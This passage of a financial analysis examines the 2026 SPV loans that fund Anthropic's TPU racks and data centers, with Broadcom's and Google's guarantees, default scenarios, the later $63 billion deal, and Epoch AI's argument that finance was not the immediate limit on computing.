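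| Size, price and buyers of each tranche, private ratings, $800 million of equity | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg or the Financial Times |
| About 16 draws | Epoch AI's analysis |

The unnamed sources are probably reliable on the main terms. Bloomberg and the Financial Times agree on the size and interest rate of every tranche, and Apollo's announcement confirms that A1 and A2 tranches exist and that banks handled them separately. There is less evidence for the reported equity and ratings.

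### What Anthropic gets

Anthropic gets more than a gigawatt of computing power without paying for it upfront. It also doesn't have to own a large number of aging chips after five years, though the lease isn't public and may include an option to buy them.

In return, Anthropic owes a fixed rent for five years, even if demand for Claude falls or a newer chip does the same work for half the price. In the second case, rivals could buy the newer chips and undercut it. Five years is a long time in this business. ChatGPT will be almost ten years old when the last of these leases ends, probably in 2032.

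The Next Web stressed that the loan isn't on Anthropic's balance sheet. That is probably true of the loan, but Anthropic will still have to record the lease as a liability once it begins. Unless Anthropic has to consolidate the SPV, its accounts will show the promised rent and leave out the SPV's debt. Since the rent has to repay the debt, the two amounts should not be very far apart. (Anthropic's prospectus, which it had filed only confidentially in June, later gave more information about its obligations.)

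### What Apollo and Blackstone get

Apollo has the most roles in the deal. It arranged the loan and lends part of the money. Its insurance company, Athene, bought some of the A2 notes to back the annuities it sells to retirees. Apollo also owns the SPV through Atlas.

Atlas's equity is only about 2% of the SPV's funding, so small losses could wipe it out, but it could also be very profitable. Suppose the lenders are fully repaid after five years and the racks are still worth a tenth of what they cost. The SPV would then own about $3.5 billion of equipment and owe nothing, and Atlas would have more than four times what it put in. This assumes that Anthropic has no right to buy the racks cheaply. If the racks were worth nothing by then, Atlas's only return would be any rent left over after the debt payments.

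Apollo also has conflicting interests because it both owns the SPV and lends to it. As an owner it wants cheap debt with few restrictions, and as a lender it wants the opposite. The outside investors, who took roughly half of the debt, were a real check on Apollo because they had their own lawyers at Milbank and could refuse to buy. Athene's customers have no say in whether Athene buys the debt.

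Blackstone hasn't disclosed how much it is lending through its credit and insurance business. It also owns around $1 billion of Anthropic's shares and is a partner in a $1.5 billion venture to bring Claude to companies owned by private equity firms. If Anthropic did badly, Blackstone could lose money on all three, with the shares losing value first and most. Any A1 or A2 notes it holds should be much safer because Broadcom backs them. Blackstone's risk as a lender therefore depends mainly on whether it kept any of the B notes.

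### What Google and Broadcom get

Google gets more users for its chips. Its parent, Alphabet, owns about 14% of Anthropic, and Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's. Google did not guarantee this loan, but it has promised to support Fluidstack's rent at the data centers where the racks will go. If Anthropic collapsed, Google could lose a large customer and most of the value of the Anthropic stake, and might have to take over leases on several data centers. It would be well placed to use those data centers, since it already runs its own models on TPUs.

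How Google and Broadcom divide the $35 billion is unclear. capefearadvisors describes the SPV as paying Google for the hardware. Google's finance chief has said that the company's cloud backlog, $462.3 billion of signed but undelivered work, includes agreements to sell TPU hardware. But in April Broadcom described the later 3.5 GW as capacity that Anthropic would get through Broadcom. In March, analysts at Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would take in $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. If those estimates are roughly right, a large part of the loan ends up with Broadcom.

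Broadcom has a strong reason to make sure its customers can pay. By early May it had made binding commitments to buy $128 billion of goods, almost all of it in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. Most of the commitments are for inventory, and they cover products for all of Broadcom's customers. If the AI companies couldn't finance their orders, Broadcom would still have to buy the parts.

The loan lets a customer with little credit history pay for its racks as they arrive. In return, Broadcom has promised to cover losses on the senior notes up to $29 billion, which the rating agency S&P considered mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. Broadcom has therefore kept much of the risk it would have had as the racks' owner, but it has not had to find the money in advance.

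Tan called the deal the first of many. At the same price per gigawatt, the whole 20 GW program would cost about $700 billion, or twenty loans of this size. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August Broadcom was already in talks to raise more than $60 billion for chips for Anthropic and others. The first loan was going to plan. Broadcom reported that installation of the first gigawatt was under way, according to *Broadcom Inc Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the company's results for its third fiscal quarter.

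### What the banks and the buyers of the notes get

Banks bought the A1 notes. Wells Fargo coordinated the sale, and BNP Paribas, Citi and UBS helped arrange it. The notes pay only one percentage point more than Treasuries, or an extra $60 million a year on $6 billion, but several of the banks also earned fees. Wells Fargo, Citi and Goldman Sachs advised Apollo, and Goldman helped sell the A2 notes with Bank of America and Morgan Stanley.

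Morgan Stanley's position is the most complicated. It was Broadcom's lead adviser, helped sell the A2 notes and, 张 reports, lent money to some of the investors who took part. An investor who borrows to buy notes earns more if they perform well, but has to find cash if their value drops and the bank asks for more collateral. Losses on the loan could therefore reach Morgan Stanley even though it doesn't appear to own much of the loan. The amount it lent to investors isn't public, so this risk may be small.

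Buyers of the A2 notes earn 5.75% and mainly take on Broadcom's credit risk. They lose money only if Anthropic and Broadcom both stop paying and the racks sell for too little to repay them.

The B notes, by contrast, gave bond investors their first chance to bet on Anthropic, which had never sold bonds and was not yet profitable. At least some of them had to decide without seeing its accounts, because Anthropic did not share its financial results early with investors in the deal. They knew its run-rate revenue, which does not account for costs, and that other investors had just valued the company at $965 billion.

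That valuation gives the B investors some comfort, because a company worth anything close to it could raise money from shareholders long before it missed a rent payment. But if Anthropic grows to ten times its size, shareholders get the benefit, and B investors still earn at most 8.5% a year, plus perhaps a small discount. If Anthropic stops paying, B investors have no promise from Broadcom, and $30 billion of other debt is repaid before theirs from whatever the racks bring in.

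## Who loses if Anthropic stops paying: Broadcom's guarantee

Investors in the A1 and A2 notes rely on two companies for repayment. Anthropic has promised to pay rent for five years, and Broadcom has provided a guarantee that applies if Anthropic doesn't pay. If Anthropic fails, the terms of that guarantee will determine who bears most of the loss.

### What Broadcom promised

Broadcom described the guarantee in one short paragraph of its June quarterly report and did not attach the agreement. The guarantee covers the customer's lease obligations if the customer defaults. Broadcom can then take over the lease, which presumably means paying the rent and finding a use for the racks. It can also arrange to sell them. Epoch AI explains that the money from a sale goes first to the A1 and A2 investors, and that Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, up to a limit. The B investors get only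 what is left after the A1 and A2 investors are fully repaid.

Broadcom would presumably choose the cheaper option. Suppose Anthropic defaults with two years left on the lease, when $12 billion of the senior notes is still outstanding and the rent is $8 billion a year. If Broadcom sold the racks for $7 billion, it would owe the senior investors the remaining $5 billion. If it instead took over the lease and rented the racks to another company for $6 billion a year, it would lose $2 billion a year, or $4 billion in total, so taking over the lease would save it $1 billion.

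This choice matters a great deal to the B investors. If Broadcom took over the lease and paid the full rent, the SPV would have the same income as before and could keep paying the B notes, even though Broadcom never guaranteed them. In the sale, the B investors would get nothing. Broadcom has no obvious reason to consider these investors when it decides.

Anthropic could also go bankrupt and keep the racks. A bankrupt US company that wants to keep leased equipment generally has to go on paying for it, and Anthropic can't serve its customers without computing power. A company that bought Anthropic would be in the same position. Lenders face more danger if Anthropic has more computing power than it can sell, because it would then want to drop leases.

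Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. The guarantee may therefore have a gap at the beginning, because there may be no missed rent for Broadcom to cover on racks still waiting for a data center.

### Why reports give three different amounts

| Amount | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About $31 billion | Debt that Broadcom was expected to support when the deal was about $36 billion | Press reports in May |
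| $30 billion | The A1 and A2 notes in the final deal | Press reports in June |
| $29 billion | The most that Broadcom can have to pay | Broadcom's quarterly report |

The $31 billion figure is out of date. The other two amounts are correct, but Broadcom hasn't explained why its maximum guarantee is $1 billion less than the notes it supports.

One likely reason is that the SPV will start repaying the early draws before it makes the last ones, so it may never owe the full $30 billion at once. For example, if it drew the money in 16 equal monthly stages and repaid each stage in equal monthly installments over five years, the senior debt would peak at about $26 billion. The $29 billion limit would then cover everything the senior investors were owed. Slower repayment in the early years would raise the peak, and slower drawing would lower it.

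### Three illustrations of a default

These cases leave out interest, legal costs and the time needed to sell the racks. They also assume Broadcom chooses a sale instead of taking over the lease.

| | Weak sale | Strong sale | Worthless racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior debt outstanding | $20 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| B notes outstanding | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Racks sell for | $8 billion | $22 billion | Nothing |
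| Broadcom pays | $12 billion | Nothing | $29 billion |
| Senior investors lose | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion |
| B investors lose | $4 billion | $2 billion | $4.5 billion |

In the weak sale, the senior investors receive the $8 billion from the racks and $12 billion from Broadcom. The B investors recover nothing.

In the strong sale, the racks sell for enough to repay the senior investors, so Broadcom owes nothing. The remaining $2 billion goes to the B investors, who get back half of what they are owed.

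With $20 billion of senior debt outstanding, each extra dollar from selling the racks saves Broadcom a dollar, up to a price of $20 billion. The next $4 billion would go entirely to the B investors, so Broadcom has little reason to hold out for more than $20 billion. If the agreement lets Broadcom control the sale, a B investor would want some say in the price.

If the racks were worthless, the limit on Broadcom's guarantee would leave $1 billion of senior debt uncovered, about 3% of what the senior investors lent. This case is very unlikely because the SPV would have to owe the full $30 billion on the day Anthropic defaulted, and nobody would have to be willing to pay anything for more than a gigawatt of fairly new chips. Atlas, the Apollo business that owns the SPV, would lose its $800 million of equity in all three cases.

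### What the guarantee is worth to investors

The gap between the 8.5% interest rate on the B notes and the 5.75% rate on the A2 notes is worth $660 million a year on $24 billion. If the SPV repaid a fifth of the A2 notes each year, the lower rate would save it about $2 billion over five years.

That is an upper limit on the guarantee's value, because part of the gap compensates A2 investors for being repaid later. Suppose the SPV had also sold notes that were repaid first but lacked Broadcom's guarantee, and that investors wanted 7% for them. The SPV sold no such notes, so the 7% is invented. Being repaid first would then account for 1.5 points of the gap, and Broadcom's guarantee for the other 1.25 points, or $300 million a year.

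The gap also gives a rough idea of how risky the B investors thought Anthropic was. If a default would cost them everything, and the A2 notes are safe, the extra interest makes up for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. Their actual estimate may have been lower, because investors usually want to be paid for uncertainty as well as for their average loss, or higher, if they expected to recover some of their money.

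Broadcom hasn't disclosed any fee for the guarantee. Its main reward is the sale of the racks.

### What used racks might sell for

The size of Broadcom's payment depends on how quickly the racks lose value compared with how quickly Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The next table assumes the SPV buys $35 billion of racks on one day and repays a fifth of the $30 billion of senior debt each year.

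| Anthropic defaults after | Senior debt left | Broadcom pays if racks lose value evenly over five years | If they lose 30% of their value each year | If they lose 50% of their value each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $6.5 billion |
| 2 years | $18 billion | Nothing | $0.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 3 years | $12 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $7.6 billion |
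| 4 years | $6 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $3.8 billion |

The senior investors are well protected against ordinary aging of the racks. Even if the racks lost 30% of their value every year, selling them would almost always repay the senior notes without Broadcom's help. At 50% a year, Broadcom would pay the most if Anthropic stopped paying after two years, when the racks would have lost three quarters of their value but more than half of the debt would remain. Broadcom would pay anywhere near $29 billion only if prices collapsed suddenly, soon after the SPV had bought most of the racks.

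Large technology companies disagree about how long their equipment lasts. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. At about the same time, Meta raised its assumption for most servers to five and a half years. Both figures fall within Moody's range of four to six years for data-center technology. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that companies were assuming overly long lives for chips with a product cycle of two or three years.

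Those assumptions determine how companies spread the cost of equipment in their accounts. Rental prices are better evidence of what the equipment can earn, and they have moved in both directions. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting machines with Nvidia's H100 chips by more than 40%, less than two years after it introduced them. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving some newer Nvidia chips by about 15%. CoreWeave reported in November 2025 that a customer had renewed a large H100 contract at a price within 5% of the original.

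The CoreWeave renewal is encouraging for lenders because the customer freely agreed to pay nearly the old price. But these prices come from a period when computing power was scarce, and Anthropic is more likely to default when there is too much of it. They are also prices for Nvidia's GPUs, which thousands of companies already know how to use.

The market for used TPUs is much smaller, because for years Google mostly rented them out through its cloud service. Google is the most likely buyer. Google executive Amin Vahdat said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. This is good evidence that TPUs keep working and that Google can use old ones, but not that another company would pay much for them.

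Other AI companies that already run models on TPUs could also use the racks, and some of Google's cloud customers are starting to buy TPU hardware. OpenAI is a less natural buyer, even though it belongs to the same Broadcom financing program, because Apollo (2026) describes the program's chips as customized for each lab. If Google were the only serious bidder, it could offer a low price, but Broadcom has the right to take over the lease, so it could refuse and rent out the racks while it waited for a better offer.

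A buyer would probably want to leave the racks where they are. They sit in data centers that Fluidstack rents, with power and cooling already connected, and moving them would take time and require another site with enough electricity. The buyer would therefore need an agreement with Fluidstack or the landlord as well. (Google's separate promise to support Fluidstack's rent protects the owners of the buildings, not the lenders who paid for the chips.)

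A shortage of electricity can either raise or lower the value of old chips. If the shortage delays new data centers, customers have to keep using the chips that are already connected. But a data center's owner may remove working chips if it can get newer ones that do twice as much work with the same power. The racks in this loan will compete with newer chips early on, since Anthropic is due to receive the next generation of TPUs from 2027.

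### A supplier guaranteeing its own sales

The main objection to the guarantee is that Broadcom's finances depend on the same demand for AI as Anthropic's. If that demand fell sharply, Anthropic might stop paying rent, and other AI companies would probably cut their orders from Broadcom, which would reduce its income. Companies with too many chips would sell them or rent them out cheaply, so the racks would bring in less and Broadcom would owe the lenders more. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor owes the most when it is least able to pay.

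Broadcom already depends on a few customers. It estimates that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to May 3, up from 40% a year earlier. Anthropic is likely to become the largest customer of Broadcom's custom-chip business in 2027, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, an October 1 Reuters report published by KSL. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that the financing was a concentrated bet on two companies earning enough revenue to support it.

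Telecoms equipment makers took a similar risk in the late 1990s. Lucent and its competitors lent new telephone and internet companies money to buy equipment from them. When many of those companies failed, the manufacturers lost the loans and the customers. Broadcom is in a stronger position than Lucent was because it receives the money for the racks upfront and pays only if the customer defaults. But its sales can still rise for a year or two before anyone learns whether the customer can pay for the racks.

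The guarantee also gives Broadcom conflicting aims. As guarantor, it wants used TPUs to hold their value, but it also supplies new ones and wants customers to upgrade. Every improvement it helps Google make to the chips will reduce what the old racks are worth. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financing partner creates potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

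Broadcom argues that the AI companies' cash shortfall is temporary. Its chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, told analysts in September that it was helping two leading AI labs bridge the gap between their current cash flow and the investments they have to make upfront, SiliconANGLE reported. If the labs' revenue catches up with their rent, Broadcom will gain sales at little cost, but if they never earn enough, it will have to pay for some of the chips it sold.

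Broadcom's guarantee therefore protects lenders well against Anthropic's own mistakes, but less reliably against a collapse in demand for AI. If Anthropic failed because a competitor built a better model while demand for AI kept growing, Google or another lab would probably want the racks, Broadcom would still have plenty of customers, and the guarantee might cost it little or nothing. In an industry-wide slump, the racks would sell for less and Broadcom would have less money coming in.

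### Whether Broadcom could pay

Broadcom looks able to pay for this loan, even in a bad case. In the quarter ended August 2, it generated $14.2 billion of cash from operations and had $13.7 billion left after capital expenditure (Broadcom, 2026). At that rate, the $12 billion payment in the weak sale would take less than three months of the remaining cash, and the full $29 billion would take about six months' worth.

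A slump in AI would reduce that cash, so a harder test is to leave out the chip business and count only income from the software Broadcom sells to large companies. In the quarter to May 3, software earned $5.6 billion of operating income before some company-wide costs, or about $22.6 billion at an annual rate. After roughly $3.1 billion of interest on Broadcom's debts, $19.5 billion would remain before taxes. Broadcom also pays shareholders about $12.4 billion a year in dividends, which it could suspend in an emergency.

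On these numbers, Broadcom could pay $12 billion from its software income within a year, but it would probably have to cut its dividend or use some of its cash. It had $19.6 billion in cash at the beginning of May and could borrow another $7.5 billion from its banks under an existing agreement. The total, $27.1 billion, is slightly less than the maximum payment.

The repayment schedule also makes the maximum payment less likely. If Anthropic pays for three years and then stops, Broadcom could owe at most the $12 billion of senior debt shown in the earlier table, even if the racks are worthless.

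In a slump, however, Broadcom's $128 billion of purchase commitments would be a larger problem than the guarantee, although it could probably resell some of the parts it had to buy. It also has $66.7 billion of its own debt, most of it not due for years. Lenders who rely on the guarantee should therefore look at what else Broadcom would owe at the same time.

### What happens when the guarantees add up

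The $29 billion limit applies only to the Apollo loan. On October 26 a second group of lenders announced $63 billion of financing for more Anthropic chips, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says Broadcom will provide residual value support equal to the whole senior portion. That portion is about $43.5 billion, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

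The two maximums add up to $72.5 billion, more than Broadcom's existing debt. This sum overstates the risk somewhat, because Anthropic should have repaid part of the first loan before Broadcom's exposure to the second peaks. The two promises may also work differently, and the second may resemble Meta's residual value guarantee for its Louisiana campus. The companies haven't disclosed the conditions for payment (황, 2026, *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*).

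Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic could use for about a third of its rent under a separate $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity. Broadcom can bring in a partner to provide the money, and the loan can convert into Anthropic shares. But if Broadcom lends the money itself, it will be paying part of the rent on chips it helped to sell. A lender might then learn little from Anthropic's on-time payments about whether Anthropic can afford the lease. Anthropic warned that some defaults could make much of its rent due at once while limiting its use of the loan, so the money might not be available in a crisis.

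Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time. This assessment seems right. Broadcom can afford to cover a loss on one gigawatt of chips. But if it supported the same share of every deal in its program of more than 20 gigawatts, its guarantees would total about $580 billion before any repayments, and its software income would not cover a large part of that.

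In August, Broadcom's competitor Nvidia announced a platform with six investment firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, meant to raise more than $500 billion of outside money over the long term. 황 reports that the firms will judge the value of the chips themselves. That gives them a reason to refuse a loan if they think the chips will lose value too quickly. Investors in Broadcom's senior notes have less reason to examine that risk, because Broadcom has taken on most of it.

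Broadcom's lenders are also starting to carry more of the risk. Broadcom did not support 13% of the debt in the June deal and about 31% of the financing, or $19.5 billion, in the October deal. Blackstone is the only firm that has committed to provide any of this junior money, and it already had a stake in Anthropic's success as a shareholder.

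## June to August 2026: More borrowing for Anthropic, and the case that finance would not limit computing

The June loan pays for chips but not for the buildings that will hold them. Anthropic gets space in those buildings from Fluidstack, which rents it from the companies behind five data-center projects. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of debt for these buildings. Their combined capacity is 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

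| Project | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

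River Bend and Meridian Arc carry over 50% more debt per megawatt than the other three. Either they cost more to build, or their lenders are financing a larger share of the cost. In the second case, the developers have less of their own money at stake, and a smaller drop in the buildings' value would hurt the lenders.

Using several developers saves time. Each brings a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment, so construction can go ahead in several places at once.

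### Lake Mariner, step by step

Lake Mariner is TeraWulf's campus in Barker, New York. The deal works in this order:

1. In August 2025 Fluidstack signed three ten-year leases for about $6.7 billion of rent in total. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025) adds that options to extend would bring the total to about $16 billion.
2. Google agreed to support the rent. It first promised $1.8 billion, then added $1.4 billion four days later, when Fluidstack took another building. Each time it received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. They cover about 14% of TeraWulf, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025).
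3. In October TeraWulf's subsidiary WULF Compute borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest, due in 2030.
4. TeraWulf puts up the buildings and has promised to fund their completion.
5. As each building opens, Fluidstack starts paying rent, and Google's support for that lease takes effect.
6. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and related services, and Fluidstack's rent repays the lenders.

If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt.

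| What could go wrong | Who has promised to help | What could still hurt lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Construction costs too much | TeraWulf | TeraWulf may run short of money |
| A building opens late | TeraWulf | Google's support for that lease hasn't started |
| Fluidstack stops paying rent | Google | Losses beyond the limits of Google's support |
| No new lender appears in 2030 | Nobody | WULF Compute may default |

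Lenders still bear the risk of delay because Google's promise begins only when the building is ready. Fluidstack's rent averages $670 million a year, and interest on the notes is $248 million a year. If a building that accounts for a third of the rent opened a year late, the other two would still bring in about $447 million before running costs, enough to pay the interest. If all three opened a year late, WULF Compute would owe $248 million in interest without rent from Fluidstack or help from Google.

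TeraWulf's promise to finish the buildings is supposed to cover that gap, but TeraWulf has far less money than Google. The lenders also have a claim on WULF Compute's assets and, until the expansion is complete, on Google's warrants, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Plans Record $3.2B Notes Offering to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2025). The warrants would give lenders little protection if the project failed, because TeraWulf's shares would probably fall sharply at the same time.

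The 2030 deadline creates a further risk. Even if all the buildings opened in time to earn four years of rent before the notes fall due, and all of that rent went to the lenders, WULF Compute would still owe them about $1.3 billion. It would need a new loan, but it would have a good case for one, because the leases would have six years left and Google would still be backing Fluidstack. The rent is about $150 per kilowatt per month, within the range for northern Virginia in 2025, so a replacement tenant might pay a similar amount if demand held up.

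The Lake Mariner notes pay 2 percentage points more than the A2 notes in the chip loan, although Google is at least as strong a guarantor as Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that investors wanted compensation for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. That is plausible, but the two effects are hard to separate because Google supports every Lake Mariner note. The notes also went on sale eight months before the chip loan, when market conditions were different.

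The Abernathy project in Texas has a similar structure but a much longer commitment. Fluidstack has made a 25-year commitment worth $9.5 billion, and Google supports $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's rent, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. The project also borrowed $1.3 billion at 7.25% in December 2025.

Because Fluidstack depends on Anthropic's payments, a default by Anthropic could trigger both Google's promises on the buildings and Broadcom's promise on the chips. The two sets of lenders have different collateral and guarantors but ultimately rely on the same customer.

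In August, a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley was trying to pass on to other investors roughly $15 billion of debt for an Anthropic data center in Hubbard, Texas. This debt is separate from the $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack projects. According to SentiSense's *Blackstone Eyes $36 Billion Debt Package for Anthropic Chip Deal*, Google owns about 20% of the Hubbard project and has agreed to cover lease and power costs if Anthropic defaults. Even with Google's support, the bonds were likely to get a junk rating.

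### The $71 billion that Anthropic had not yet raised

On August 27, *Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip-Lease Debt in 60 Days* (Park, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accumulated $71 billion in debt through SPVs in about 60 days. The figure adds the June loan of about $35 billion to a second deal of $36 billion, which had not closed. The article calls that deal's terms preliminary and says that Anthropic's total would exceed $71 billion "if finalized".

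The $36 billion comes from a Bloomberg report of August 4. According to Longport's *Blackstone to Lead $36 Billion Financing Deal*, which relays that report, Blackstone had begun approaching investors about a loan of at least that size. This loan is separate from the $36 billion loan that Apollo and Blackstone were marketing in May, which became the June loan. Anthropic's SPVs owed much less than $71 billion in August, because Blackstone was still seeking investors for the new loan and the lenders had paid out only part of the June loan, which the SPV draws as the racks arrive.

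The plans had grown by August 20, when Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was seeking to borrow up to $100 billion for chips for Anthropic and other companies. The debt would include $60 billion to $70 billion of senior notes and about $30 billion of junior notes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026). This is probably why some reports gave the figure as "more than $60 billion" and others as $100 billion.

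The second transaction to go ahead was the $63 billion financing of October 26. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt, and Blackstone is providing part of the junior debt. This financing probably came out of the August talks. In the Wallstreetcn article *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, 董 (2026) describes it as only Broadcom's second large chip financing of the year, which rules out a separate $36 billion deal with Broadcom's support in between.

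| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A little over 1 GW | About 1.5 GW |
| First deliveries | Mid-2026 | 2027 |
| Senior debt | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Return on junior debt | 8.5% | More than 10% offered to Blackstone |
| Total financing per gigawatt | About $35 billion | About $42 billion |

*Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) is the source for the October capacity and Blackstone's return. It was published a week before the announcement, so the final terms may differ. The higher cost per gigawatt may simply reflect newer chips.

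Reports also differ slightly on the split between senior and junior debt. The table uses Reuters' figures. 董, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives about $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, which total $60 billion rather than $63 billion. In that account, Blackstone provides $9 billion of the junior debt. No other firm had committed any junior money, so roughly half of it apparently still needed a lender.

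Broadcom's promise also works differently this time. According to Bloomberg's account of a regulatory filing, if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and what the racks sell for. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding, 72.5% would be about $36 billion. If the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay about $16 billion. Broadcom considers a payment unlikely.

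Broadcom ties the financing to an earlier agreement with deliveries from 2027, so the chips are probably part of the 3.5 gigawatts it announced in April. If so, Anthropic's use of them depends on its continued commercial success, a condition that didn't apply to the first gigawatt. The public documents don't explain how that condition fits with a lease whose payments have to repay $63 billion.

### A platform for 20 gigawatts

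The June loan was the first under Broadcom's AI XPV Platform, a program with Apollo and Blackstone. The three companies said the program was "designed to enable" more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028.

This was a goal, not a commitment to lend. Broadcom called Apollo and Blackstone "initial anchor investors", but the only amount in the announcement was the $35 billion for the first deal. Each later deal needs a customer to sign a lease, lenders who accept its terms and, if it is structured like the first two deals, a guarantee from Broadcom.

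The June and October transactions together cover about 2.5 gigawatts, or an eighth of the goal. The October deal may not count toward it, though, because its announcement doesn't mention the platform or name Apollo.

Broadcom's sales forecasts also suggest that 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 is ambitious. In September its chief executive, Hock Tan, expected AI revenue of $115 billion over the next year and $230 billion the year after, SiliconANGLE reported. That is $345 billion from all of Broadcom's AI customers, while 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion at the June price. The forecasts and the 20-gigawatt figure can both be right only if a large part of the money goes to other suppliers or much of the equipment arrives at the very end of the period.

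The platform may still make later loans easier to arrange. Lawyers can reuse contracts, investors can compare prices, and the first loan will produce a payment record. But the October deal shows that a shared framework doesn't guarantee the same lenders or the same terms.

### Epoch AI's case that money was not the immediate limit

Developers of the most advanced AI models now plan data centers that cost far more than the companies earn. If they couldn't borrow the difference, computing power would grow more slowly, and AI progress might slow too. On August 12, Epoch AI argued that such a slowdown was unlikely in the near term, using Anthropic as its test case.

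Anthropic announced its $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, lenders had promised $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings, nearly $50 billion in all. Anthropic didn't need the money itself, because its promise to pay rent attracted the lenders and its suppliers' guarantees made most of the debt cheaper. Epoch AI concluded that if lenders would finance Anthropic on this scale when it was much smaller, they should finance larger projects as the leading labs grow.

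Comparing the total with $9 billion of revenue overstates how much risk lenders took. The chip loan, 69% of the total, closed in June, after Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Epoch AI says investors put together much of the financing in early 2026, before revenue spiked. But Anthropic's annualized revenue was already above $30 billion when Broadcom disclosed on April 6 that it was talking to financial partners.

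Some of the building loans are better evidence of early confidence. TeraWulf, Cipher and the Abernathy project together raised about $6.2 billion, nearly all of it between October and December 2025. But TeraWulf announced its notes before Anthropic announced the building program, so the investors who bought them were mostly judging TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google. Their purchases showed little about what lenders thought of Anthropic.

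Guarantees matter for most of the $49.7 billion. Broadcom supports $30 billion of it, and Google gives some support to the projects behind another $15.2 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 9%, is B notes with no such support. Epoch AI rightly points to these notes as evidence that some investors will take a direct risk on Anthropic, but they are a small sample. The rest of the borrowing is better evidence that lenders trust Google and Broadcom than that they trust Anthropic.

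Investors' willingness to make a loan also doesn't show that they were right to make it. In August, Anthropic had only just begun paying rent on the new racks and had several years of payments left.

### Will revenue keep growing?

The argument depends on the labs' revenue continuing to grow, because each new gigawatt adds years of fixed rent. A gigawatt of chips costs Anthropic roughly $8 billion a year on the simple repayment schedule used for the June loan, and the building to house them adds nearly $2 billion at Lake Mariner's rates. Anthropic's rent for one gigawatt is therefore about $10 billion a year before electricity and other running costs.

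In May, Anthropic planned to get 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. At $10 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $50 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's run-rate revenue that month. Anthropic would also have to pay for the first gigawatt and for its Amazon and Nvidia chips.

| Annual revenue | Rent for 5 GW at $10 billion each | Rent as a share of revenue |
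|---|---|---|
| $47 billion (May run rate) | $50 billion | 106% |
| $100 billion (assumed) | $50 billion | 50% |
| $200 billion (assumed) | $50 billion | 25% |

Anthropic doesn't have to pay all that rent at once, and its revenue, which grew fivefold in five months, could easily double before the chips arrive. But slower growth could still cause trouble. If revenue settled at $60 billion a year, Anthropic couldn't afford this plan without new money from investors.

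Borrowing can also cause some of the revenue growth, because more chips let Anthropic serve more customers. A shortage of finance could therefore slow the growth that lenders are counting on. Epoch AI's argument is strongest while customers want more computing power than the labs can supply, as they did in the spring.

### Will suppliers keep guaranteeing the debt?

In September Tan said Broadcom was considering residual value guarantees for two AI labs, and the October deal included one. Google's support for Hubbard also went beyond the Fluidstack projects. Epoch AI's prediction that larger deals would follow was therefore correct for at least the next two months.

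The terms got worse, however. Lenders had to take a larger share of the October deal without a guarantee than they had with the June loan, and Anthropic was offering Blackstone at least 1.5 percentage points more than the B notes paid. On $19.5 billion of junior debt, that would cost about $290 million more a year. Some banks considered pulling out in October and stayed only after Broadcom agreed to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses, 董 reports.

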